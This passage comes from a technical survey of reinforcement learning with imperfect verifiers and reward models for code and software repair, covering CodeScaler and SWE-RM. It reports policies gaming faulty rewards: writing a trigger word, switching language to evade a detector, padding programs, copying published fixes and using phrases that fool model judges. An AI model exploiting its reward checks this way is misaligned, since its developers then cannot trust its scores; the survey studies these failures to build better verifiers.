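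Even extreme false negatives did less harm. When the verifier rejected every response in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its responses. Both then learned the arithmetic. A policy can avoid this kind of error by changing how it writes, but not if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a class of problems.

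Using an accurate verifier at every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays. The policy still learned the trigger, but once every response earned a reward from the faulty verifier, the steps that used it had no effect and the policy learned from the steps with the accurate verifier. Where the faulty verifier caused a collapse, using an accurate one every ten steps only slowed the collapse. Preventing it required using one every two steps. Making the faulty verifier less predictable also helped. When it rewarded "python" only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

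How easily a policy finds a trigger depends on what it already tends to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" in these experiments, so that error had no effect on it. Simple search can find flaws quickly when responses that exploit them are available. Ray had a search program choose among templates for answering arithmetic questions, with a deliberately faulty checker as the reward. The program's average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of its answers passed a strict checker.

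### Weak tests that did little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of naturally occurring false positives. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task, and an extended version called MBPP+ adds about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five runs using the original tests and five using only the added ones. Everything else was the same. Zhang then used the added tests to grade both sets of models on tasks outside the training set.

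The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On the new tasks, the models trained with the stricter tests were only 0.20 points ahead, with an estimated upper limit of 0.75 points. Zhang set the main comparisons and a 1.5-point margin before running the experiment, which makes this stronger evidence than a result picked out afterwards.

Only some of the extra reward went to wrong programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original tests but failed the added ones, and confirmed 47.6% as real errors. In many of the others, the added tests were at fault or the task allowed both interpretations. For two other small models, the share of real errors was 45% and 63%.

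The share of rewarded programs that failed the added tests was at its long-run level from the first training steps. Gupta and Joshi note that in a longer run it had still not grown after 800 steps. The untrained models had produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have rewarded mistakes the models already made without teaching them to look for weak tests.

This result is compatible with the collapses in the arithmetic experiments because the policies could learn different things from the errors. In the arithmetic experiments, one habit earned a reward on every problem, so each success made the policy more likely to use it on the next. On MBPP, a wrong program that passes the three tests for one task earns no reward on another. Training could make that program more common on its own task, but the policy had no general habit to carry over to new tasks. In the largest group of these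 errors, all 55 wrong programs that Zhang found were different. Correct programs still passed the tests, so the policy could keep improving.

Zhang's finding of no harm may not extend to stronger policies or longer tasks, and Zhang claims it only for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short exercises. Some software agents have learned to copy published fixes, and some policies have learned phrases that fool a model judge. Both tricks work across many tasks. In Zhang's experiment, sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model took little compute and predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of those rewards.

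### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and a developer knows both rates, the formula for the average reward can be rearranged to undo them:

*corrected reward = (reward − f) / J*

With the model judge that Cai and colleagues tested, an accepted response gets a reward of (1 − 0.336)/0.502, or 1.32, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.336)/0.502, or −0.67. Correct responses then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier, but individual rewards vary more. With a J of 0.1, the rewards for accepted and rejected responses would differ by 10, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier, so a single wrong verdict would have a large effect.

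Cai and colleagues call this a backward correction. They also propose a forward correction, which adjusts the weights in the training update and needs only the false negative rate. A small model can estimate that rate during training by rechecking about 10% of the responses that the rules reject. Like HERO's problem weights, both corrections must come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. Egashira and colleagues say the effect is equivalent to changing the learning rate, which fits the idea that random errors mainly affect training speed.

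*Noise-corrected GRPO* describes a similar method that estimates how often verdicts flip and adjusts the update. How much these corrections help depends on the errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when researchers added false negatives tied to the answer's format. They also report that with real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over ordinary rule-based rewards. With reward models, whose error rates it estimated from labelled examples, Noise-corrected GRPO gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

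Wrong reference answers are harder to correct for. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers replaced correct references with a model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of them lowered the average score on five benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the references helped. When a question's reference is wrong, no correct response can pass, so J is zero or negative for that question. Scaling the update by an average over all questions can't correct its direction.

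Nobody has tested these corrections against errors that a policy can learn to trigger. There is little reason to expect them to work, because they treat all accepted responses alike. A fake program containing "python" would get the same corrected reward as a correct sum.

### Training only on rejections

Some checks, such as a handful of valid tests for a program, are reliable only when they reject a response. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this for Qwen3-4B in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. On three code benchmarks, 21% to 65% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. On a set of logic puzzles, 73% of the solutions that met the basic constraints were wrong. When the model looked for errors in its own answers to olympiad mathematics problems, 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but 46% of those it accepted were also wrong.

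Their method, NOPO, therefore never directly reinforces an accepted response. It only penalizes rejected ones, and the penalty weakens once a response has become less likely than it was under the starting model. NOPO also multiplies the penalty by the share of the group the verifier accepted. If three of eight responses pass, each of the five failures gets a weight of 3/8. If all eight fail, the weight is zero, because the failures alone do not show what the policy should do instead.

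Xu and colleagues compared the methods by the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 48.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 48.3% | 52.1% |

NOPO beat GRPO in nine of the ten comparisons behind these averages, but the measure may favour NOPO. GRPO trains the policy to repeat responses that pass, which can make a single attempt more accurate while reducing the variety among 16 attempts. NOPO leaves more variety, so these figures don't show which method is better for someone who asks a question once.

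The method also relies on rejections being right. This assumption is reasonable for the example tests in a contest problem, but the hidden tests for software repairs often reject correct patches. The method can learn only from errors the verifier finds, and Qwen3-4B flagged just 12.5% of its wrong olympiad answers.

### Models that improved with random rewards

If a verifier rewards answers at random, J is zero and the policy should learn nothing. Yet in an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME, held after the model's release.

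The researchers who found this effect attribute it to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. They argue that clipping can favour what the model already tends to write, even when the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which works well for it, and training made this more common.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains from random rewards to contamination, meaning that the benchmark was in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the effect, and also reports gains from random rewards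 in strong models outside the Qwen family.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports the view that earlier training matters most. Qwen2.5-Math was trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. When the researchers trained a Llama model on more mathematical text before reinforcement learning, it then responded much as Qwen does. This doesn't rule out contamination, since a large collection of mathematical text may include benchmark problems.

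A model can also score higher without learning any new mathematics. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, untrained Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the sums with the usual sampling setting and 53.3% with a less random one. Training that only makes a policy more consistent can have a similar effect. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, therefore argues against measuring what a model learned from correct verdicts by subtracting the gain with random rewards from the gain with correct ones. In the MATH-500 experiment, that subtraction would give 7.7 points, but part of the difference may come from pushing the policy towards its own most common answer.

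The dispute also affects the evidence on verifier errors. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. If such a model improves on MATH-500 regardless of the reward, its good score after training with 40% of the rewards reversed is weak evidence of how well RLVR tolerates errors. The arithmetic experiments are less open to this objection, because a program generated the sums for the study and OLMo showed the same pattern as Qwen.

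## CodeScaler: a reward model in place of contest tests

Collections of contest problems with reliable tests are small, which limits how much developers can train on test verdicts. CodeScaler is a reward model designed to replace those verdicts. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *CODESCALER* that policies trained on the model's scores solved more problems than policies trained on the verdicts.

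### Pairs of passing and failing programs

The team started from DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 problems, each with at least five tests and an official solution that passes them all. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on these problems with GRPO for 250 steps, using test verdicts as the reward. They discarded the programs it wrote in the first 100 steps and formed 52,574 pairs from the rest, each with one program that passed every test and one that failed at least one. They added roughly 30% more pairs in which the worse program solves a different problem, so that the reward model would learn to give low scores to good code that doesn't solve the given problem.

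They then fine-tuned Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters, on these pairs. The training used the Bradley-Terry loss, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the passing program is the better one:

*probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(passing score − failing score))*

*loss = −ln(probability)*

In one problem, a string of 1s and 0s represents black and white balls, and the program must find the fewest swaps of neighbours that move all the black balls to the right. For "100" the answer is 2. A short, correct program counts the black balls to the left of each white ball and returns 2. A longer, incorrect program counts those to the right and returns 0. The finished CodeScaler scored the correct program 3.969 and the wrong one 7.531. The difference is −3.562, so the probability is 2.8% and the loss is 3.59. With the scores swapped,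 the probability would be 97.2% and the loss 0.03. Training on such a pair would therefore raise the correct program's score and lower the wrong one's.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it. A score of 4 therefore has no fixed meaning, such as a particular chance of passing the tests.

### From score to reward

A sandbox fails code that cannot run, but a reward model may give it a high score. The team therefore accepts a response only if it contains a single code block that parses as valid Python. The parser checks only syntax, so a program that uses an undefined variable still passes.

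Invalid code gets a reward of zero. That alone would not be enough, because 32.2% of the first rollouts had negative scores, and invalid code would have ranked above them. The team therefore converts the score of valid code into a positive reward:

*reward = ln(1 + e^score)*

A score of −2 becomes 0.13, while high scores hardly change. The table adds two invented responses to the pair above and applies GRPO's formula to the group.

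| Response | Score | Reward | Advantage, CodeScaler | Advantage, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long program, wrong | 7.531 | 7.53 | +1.48 | −0.58 |
| Short program, correct | 3.969 | 3.99 | +0.35 | +1.73 |
| Another wrong program | −2 | 0.13 | −0.89 | −0.58 |
| Code that does not parse | none | 0 | −0.94 | −0.58 |

CodeScaler's mistake causes training to reinforce the wrong program most. The penalty for invalid code worked as intended. The share of invalid responses rose to between 30% and 37% early in training, then fell to about 7% for an 8-billion-parameter policy and 1.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

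### Training on scores and on tests

Zhu and colleagues trained policies on DeepCoder with four different rewards. The table shows the share of each policy's programs that passed the tests, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 24.96% | 31.79% |
| Tests, all must pass | 37.01% | 39.12% |
| CodeScaler | 38.56% | 43.35% |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19% | 38.17% |
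| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 29.33% | 35.08% |

CodeScaler leads tests by 1.55 points for the smaller policy and 4.23 for the larger one. The paper gives one score per setting, with no range over repeated runs, so the smaller lead could be partly due to chance.

The team attributes CodeScaler's lead to its more detailed scores. When every program in a group fails, test verdicts provide no signal, while CodeScaler still ranks the programs. Tests can also give partial credit. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a reward proportional to the share of tests passed and reports that training converges faster with it than with an all-or-nothing reward. Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler only with an all-or-nothing reward, so partial credit from tests might produce part of the same lead without a reward model.

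CodeScaler also beat tests on KodCode and rStarCoder, two collections with machine-made tests, by 0.64 to 2.18 points. These tests can be weak. One rStarCoder problem allows values of *n* up to 30, but its tests stop at 9. A program that tries every possibility follows about 33,000 paths for *n* = 9 and over 100 million billion for *n* = 30, so it passes the tests but is useless at *n* = 30. For the 14-billion-parameter policy, CodeScaler's lead was about twice as large on DeepCoder, although one would expect a reward model to help most where the tests are this weak. The reason may be that CodeScaler was trained on the DeepCoder problems.

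### Why two earlier reward models did worse

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built AceCodeRM, a reward model for code. They had GPT-4o-mini write about 20 tests for each of 124,000 questions. A stronger coding model then answered each question, and the team kept only the tests its answer passed. They formed about 300,000 pairs of programs. In each pair, the better program passed more than 80% of the tests, and the worse one passed some tests but had a pass rate at least 40 percentage points lower.

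Using AceCodeRM to pick the best of 16 programs written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the model's average score to 47.7%, from 40.9% for a single program. As a training reward, AceCodeRM gave better results than tests for only one of three policies. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base reached 49.1% when trained with AceCodeRM's scores and 52.3% when trained with tests, a gap that Zeng and colleagues attribute to possible gaming of the reward model.

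The loose 80% threshold explains little of the difference from CodeScaler. When Zhu and colleagues counted programs as correct if they passed more than 70% of the tests, the trained policy's score fell only from 38.56% to 37.94%. Better tests and a different starting model are more likely causes.

Part of Skywork's low score comes from training without CodeScaler's syntax check and reshaped reward. Adding them raised the score from 29.33% to 32.0%. Fine-tuning on the new pairs then raised it to 38.56%, so the pairs account for about 70% of the total improvement.

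### Adding 20,000 problems without tests

The team next had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems, without tests, by combining topics that often occur together in existing problems. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with CodeScaler on all 44,000 problems scored 39.60%.

The paper's abstract reports this as a gain of 14.64 points, which is measured from the untrained model. Training on the original 24,000 problems provided 13.60 of those points, and the new problems added the other 1.04. Most of this came from Codeforces problems, where the score rose from 19.61% to 22.18%, while the score on CodeContests fell slightly. If the run had the usual 250 steps of 128 problems each, it covered only 32,000 problems, and a longer run might gain more.

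The other reward models did badly here too. With Skywork, responses grew extremely long and training collapsed, while the policy trained with AceCodeRM got steadily worse.

### The tenfold speed-up

CodeScaler can also select one of several programs for a new problem, and Zhu and colleagues report a tenfold speed-up for this use. They compared it with CURE, which Wang, Yang and colleagues described in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In CURE, one model writes both the candidate programs and the tests, and the system picks the candidate that passes the most tests. On Codeforces, only 45.6% of the tests written by CURE's 7-billion-parameter model were correct, but selection can still work because wrong tests rarely favour wrong programs over correct ones.

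For *N* candidates and *M* tests per problem, the times are:

*with tests: N × write candidate + M × write test + N × M × run test*

*with CodeScaler: N × write candidate + N × score*

The team measured these steps on 467 Codeforces problems, with eight candidates and eight tests each, using one A100 graphics chip. The last column shows each measurement divided by the number of operations.

| Step | Operations | Total time | Time each |
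|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 3,736 | 979.3 s | 262 ms |
| Running tests | 29,888 | 516.7 s | 17.3 ms |
| Scoring programs | 3,736 | 146.1 s | 39.1 ms |

CURE takes 1,496 seconds, 10.2 times as long as CodeScaler. Writing tests takes about two thirds of that time. If the tests already exist, CURE takes 516.7 seconds to CodeScaler's 146.1, or 3.5 times as long. The gap also narrows with more candidates per problem, because they all share the same tests. With 64 candidates per problem, CodeScaler would be 4.4 times as fast.

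These ratios exclude the time to write the candidates, which is the same for both methods. If a candidate takes as long to write as a test, the whole process is only 2.2 times as fast with CodeScaler.

Scoring a program takes as long as running it on about 2.3 tests (39.1/17.3), so scoring is faster only when a candidate has three or more existing tests. This break-even point assumes that testing time grows in proportion to the number of tests and that the hardware and the number of tests running in parallel stay the same. Doubling the processors available for tests could raise the break-even point to about 4.5 tests. The comparison covers only time and leaves out the higher price of graphics chips.

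Checking time is not always proportional to the number of tests. A judge that requires every test to pass can stop at the first failure, so it can reject wrong programs quickly. A program that never finishes takes much longer, because the judge waits until the time limit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes limits of 10 to 30 seconds, and scoring 256 programs takes about 10 seconds.

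A learned model could also reduce the computation needed to check generated tests. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict whether a new test will work, cover more of the code and catch more artificial bugs, without running it. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69. These predictions replace running the tests, but another model still has to write them.

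### Training time without running code

Zhu and colleagues timed only selection. Faster scoring need not shorten training by as much, because checks can overlap with other work.

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured whole training runs in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*. They did not test a reward model, but one of their rewards is a score from Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style without running it. They trained two ordinary language models and two diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The table averages the published scores over five benchmarks. The last column compares training on test results with training on simple format and syntax checks, which take about as long as Pylint.

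| Model | Before training | Pylint | Tests | Training time with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.1% | 70.0% | 72.6% | 2.06 times |
| Seed-Coder | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.1% | 1.93 times |
| DiffuCoder | 53.9% | 55.5% | 52.2% | about the same |
| Dream-Coder | 58.8% | 61.4% | 59.4% | about the same |

Leaving out the tests therefore roughly halved training time for the ordinary models. Shorter responses may explain part of the saving, because the choice of reward also changed how much these models wrote. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, compared with 16,384 in CodeScaler's training. The saving would probably be smaller with longer responses, because generation would take up more of each step.

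The accuracy figures are weak evidence that tests are unnecessary. Pylint does not check whether a program solves the problem. As a reward for Seed-Coder, it did as well as tests, but neither reward changed the model's average score by more than 0.6 points. The runs used 1,438 hard problems and a single random seed. Solving one more or one fewer problem on HumanEval, one of the five benchmarks, changes the score on that benchmark by 0.6 points.

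### The tests behind the scores

CodeScaler moves test execution to an earlier stage. It learns from pairs collected during a full training run in which a sandbox tested every program. At 128 problems per step and eight programs per problem, 250 steps produce 256,000 programs. Training one policy directly on tests requires testing the same number, so a developer who builds CodeScaler saves test runs only from the second policy onward.

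Reusing the reward model with other policies seems practical. It was trained on programs from an 8-billion-parameter policy but also worked for one with 14 billion parameters, and it improved selection for models from other families. For example, using it to choose among eight programs written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised that model's CodeContests score from 15.90% to 21.76%.

The quality of the original tests still matters. Zhu and colleagues built a second reward model from programs graded by KodCode's machine-generated tests, then trained a policy on rStarCoder with each reward model.

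| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30% | 29.44% | 13.19% |
| Reward model from KodCode | 23.79% | 28.19% | 11.58% |
| Reward model from DeepCoder | 24.50% | 30.75% | 15.95% |

On two of the three benchmarks, the reward model built from weaker tests did worse than running rStarCoder's tests. The reward model therefore has to be built from good tests to outperform running ordinary ones.

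### How often the ranking is right

Given one correct and one incorrect program, CodeScaler scores the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. Four correct and four incorrect programs form 16 such pairs, so CodeScaler would put about two in the wrong order. The figure comes from programs written for DeepCoder problems, which CodeScaler had trained on, so accuracy on new problems may be lower.

The top-scoring program in a group was correct 79.8% of the time. The paper does not give the share for a program chosen at random, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed. The paper also calls the scores well calibrated, but its evaluation measured only how well they separate correct programs from incorrect ones. Calibration would require a given score to correspond to a known probability that the program is correct.

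Top-scoring programs that were wrong were on average 28% longer than correct ones and contained 37% more algorithm-related keywords. Harder problems need longer programs and cause more failures, which could explain part of this difference. But in the ball problem, both programs answer the same question, and the longer, wrong one scored higher.

A policy could exploit a preference for length by padding its programs. To check for gaming, the team extended one run from 250 to 650 steps, and CodeScaler's scores and the share of correct programs rose together throughout. Training did not collapse as it did with AceMath-7B-RM's scores in mathematics, but the run covers only one policy on the problems most familiar to CodeScaler.

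### Verifiers that reason before choosing

CodeScaler reads a program once and outputs a number. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) studies verifiers that write out their reasoning before answering. Each verifier is given two to five programs for a contest problem and must pick the only one that passes every test. Guessing would succeed 32% of the time. The team trained the verifiers with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for the right choice, then removed one part of the method at a time. The table shows average accuracy over four test sets.

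| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Short reasoning only | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| Fixed set of earlier responses | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Correct responses only | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |

The smallest verifier depended most on learning from its own new responses instead of a fixed set, while the largest depended most on long reasoning. The full method allowed 16,384 tokens per response, and the short-reasoning version allowed 4,096. A 14-billion-parameter verifier trained to reason in the longer style reached 62.7% when limited to 4,096 tokens, so most of its advantage came from the extra length. Learning from wrong choices as well as right ones helped at every size.

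Accuracy fell when the wrong programs were nearly right. The largest verifier was right 88.0% of the time when the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests, but only 66.8% when they passed 70% to 90%. Venkatkrishna and colleagues had trained it only on the easier cases, so more varied training might narrow the gap. A strong policy is likely to produce many nearly correct programs, and a full set of tests is most valuable for these. Long reasoning helps a verifier judge them, but a verifier that may write thousands of tokens per verdict lacks the speed that makes CodeScaler attractive.

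## SWE-RM: a reward model for software repairs

Like CodeScaler, SWE-RM scores code without running it, but its input is an agent's whole attempt at a software repair, including every command and its output. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built it both to choose among finished attempts and to supply a reward in training. They found that a reward model that chooses well among attempts can still make training collapse.

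### From an attempt to a probability

SWE-RM has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. It reads the log of the attempt and the final patch, then answers YES or NO to the question of whether the agent resolved the user's request. The score compares the probabilities of the two answers:

*score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))*

To label SWE-RM's training data, the team ran fail-to-pass tests, which check the repair, on more than 400,000 agent attempts at tasks from four public collections. About 100,000 attempts were usable. The team also dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, since their tests are often unfair. This removes some tests that are too strict but none that are too loose, so wrong patches that passed loose tests are still labelled as resolved.

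### Two reward models that select equally well

Developers usually judge reward models for software repairs by best-of-N selection. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of SWE-RM, A and B, on SWE-bench Verified. Using A to choose among attempts raised the share of tasks solved by 4.7 percentage points, and using B raised it by 4.5. When each version supplied the reward in training, the policy improved steadily with A, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

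Selection depends only on which attempt gets the top score. To measure the whole ranking, the team used AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

They also measured expected calibration error (ECE), which shows how far scores are from true probabilities. The calculation sorts attempts into bins by score, here ten, and compares each bin's average score with the share of its attempts that are correct:

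*ECE = sum over bins of (attempts in bin / all attempts) × |share correct − average score|*

The table shows an invented group of six attempts at one task, scored by two reward models, X and Y. The advantages come from GRPO's formula.

| Attempt | Correct? | Score, X | Advantage, X | Score, Y | Advantage, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | +1.29 | 0.9 | +1.29 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | +0.96 | 0.3 | −0.64 |
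| 3 | Yes | 0.7 | +0.64 | 0.2 | −0.96 |
| 4 | No | 0.3 | −0.64 | 0.8 | +0.96 |
| 5 | No | 0.2 | −0.96 | 0.7 | +0.64 |
| 6 | No | 0.1 | −1.29 | 0.1 | −1.29 |

Both models pick attempt 1, so they are equally good at selection. But X scores the correct attempt higher in all nine pairs of a correct and a wrong attempt, for an AUC of 1, while Y does so in only five, for an AUC of 0.56. With two bins split at 0.5, the ECE is 0.20 for X and 0.47 for Y. Training uses every score in the group, so Y would penalise two correct attempts and reinforce two wrong ones. Its average advantage is +0.11 for wrong attempts and −0.11 for correct ones.

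A reward model that scored all six attempts 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, because half of them are correct, but it would provide no training signal.

Version A's AUC was 0.095 higher than version B's and its ECE was about a third as large, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the collapse. The training data also differed. Both versions used 20,000 examples, but B's came from one agent model and one collection, with four failures for every success.

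Shum and colleagues argue that poor calibration biases training, but their derivation uses the score directly as the reward. In training, they subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which cancels some calibration errors. For example, halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the advantages unchanged. Their AUC also pools attempts at different tasks, so a model can raise it by recognising easy tasks without getting better at ranking attempts at the same task. Both measures distinguished A from B, but a ranking measure calculated within each task would be closer to what training uses.

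### What improved the scores

When the reward model was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, choosing from a larger pool of attempts could reduce the number of tasks solved. A single wrong attempt that scores too high can be chosen over a correct one, and a larger pool is more likely to contain such an attempt. With more than 20,000 examples, larger pools generally helped. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 examples barely improved selection further, but the model separated correct from wrong attempts more clearly. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.481 with 500 examples and about 0.07 with 100,000.

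The ratio of successes to failures in the training data mainly affected calibration. On attempts by the agent model Qwen3-Coder-Flash, ECE was 0.080 with two successes per failure and 0.349 with one success per eight failures. AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778, and selection from 62.0% to 60.2%. A likely reason is that a reward model trained mostly on failures predicts too low a chance of success for Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which solves about half of the tasks.

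Context length, the amount of text a model can read at once, strongly affected selection. The table gives results for choosing among 32 attempts by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Context length (tokens) | Attempts short enough to score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

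A single attempt by this model solves 67.0% of the tasks, so a reward model that can read only 16,000 tokens is no better than choosing an attempt at random. The last increase in the limit, from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, let the reward model read hardly any more attempts, so the gain of 1.4 points, or seven tasks, may be partly chance.

### Selection results in December 2025

The final SWE-RM raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% and Qwen3-Coder-Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%, which was then the highest score for an open model. When two earlier reward models, from SWE-Gym and DeepSWE, chose among the same Qwen3-Coder-Max attempts, the scores were 65.4% and 66.2%, slightly below the 67.0% for a single attempt.

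The earlier models' AUCs were 0.752 and 0.740, not far below SWE-RM's 0.768. Their shorter context probably explains much of the gap in how well the models select among repair attempts. The SWE-Gym model has a context limit of 32,000 tokens, and at that length, selecting with SWE-RM did little better than making a single attempt.

These scores are now far below the top score, which had reached 97% by September 2026, so selection can add little on this benchmark.

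### Adding the score to the test verdict

For training, Shum and colleagues add SWE-RM's score to a number that depends on the tests:

*resolved: reward = 1 + score*

*unfinished: reward = −0.5 + score*

*finished but not resolved: reward = score*

A resolved attempt with a score of 0.8 gets a reward of 1.8, and an unresolved one with a score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6. The table adds two more invented attempts and compares the resulting advantages with those from tests alone.

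| Test result | Score | Combined reward | Advantage, combined | Advantage, tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 0.8 | 1.8 | +1.61 | +1.73 |
| Not resolved | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.03 | −0.58 |
| Not resolved | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.62 | −0.58 |
| Unfinished | 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.02 | −0.58 |

The combined reward no longer penalises a failed attempt that SWE-RM scores highly. It also provides a signal when every attempt fails, as HERO does in mathematics. HERO's reward model can change a reward by at most 0.1 in either direction, whereas SWE-RM can add up to 1, as much as passing the tests does. If SWE-RM scores a resolved attempt 0.05 and an unresolved one 0.95, their rewards are 1.05 and 0.95, which are nearly equal although only the first attempt passed the tests. Calibration therefore matters more here than when the score is the whole reward, because the size of the scores determines how much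 weight the tests have.

The team trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with each kind of reward. It reached 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified with tests alone and 54.8% with the combined reward. With SWE-RM alone, it improved faster at first but ended worse than with the combined reward, probably because errors in the scores mattered more later in training. The table shows the results on four other benchmarks. The last row is for a reward model trained on only 5,000 examples, which has a lower AUC and poor calibration.

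| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The three-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is a difference of 15 tasks, each attempted once, so it could be partly due to chance. The combined reward also beat tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other four benchmarks, which makes a real improvement more likely. Better tests might help as much, since stricter tests brought a similar gain in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

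A separate reward model may also be unnecessary. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the policy compare pairs of its own failed attempts, with the reference patch as a guide. They turned the comparisons into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, so a failed attempt always ranked below a successful one. Qwen3-14B scored 34.7% on SWE-bench Verified with this method and 32.1% with tests alone. Random adjustments within the same range did not produce the same gain.

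### The cost of scoring without tests

The combined reward takes more computation than tests alone because it runs both the tests and the reward model. Using SWE-RM alone would eliminate only the final tests, which took about 4% of rollout time in Du and colleagues' measurements.

Scoring long attempts also takes computation. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent DeepSWE-Preview used about 850,000 tokens to generate 16 attempts at a task, and that a reward model had to process about as many to score them. A model reads tokens faster than it writes them because it can read many at once, and SWE-RM writes only a one-word answer.

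Once the 400,000 attempts had been generated, training SWE-RM took about 20 hours on four machines with H100 chips. The sandboxes for those attempts would cost about $5,000 at the 1.2 cents per rollout estimated for Liu and colleagues' run, excluding the cost of running the models that generated the attempts.

### Simulating the environment as well

SWE-RM keeps the agent's sandbox, while *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of it with language models. A simple sandbox carries out commands that list, read or edit files. When the agent runs a program or a test, a model predicts the printed output, any error messages and whether the command succeeded. After the agent submits its patch, another model writes a simulated test report and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

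Both models see the reference patch, and the one that gives the reward also sees the hidden tests. The agent sees neither.

To test how well the simulated output worked, the team had the model MiniMax-M2.1 attempt SWE-bench Verified and graded its patches with real tests. It solved 68.4% of the tasks in real containers. With simulated output, it solved 60.2% using a 72-billion-parameter simulator, 55.2% using a 32-billion-parameter one, and 59.4% using GLM-4.7, a general model with no special training for simulation.

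The 32-billion-parameter model's simulated tests agreed with the real ones 75.4% of the time, and the larger model's agreed 77.0% of the time. The smaller model rejects 23% of patches that pass the real tests, and its published precision and accuracy imply that it accepts about 27% of those that fail. Its J (true positive rate minus false positive rate) is therefore about 0.50, so even if its errors were random, training would take roughly twice as many steps as with real tests.

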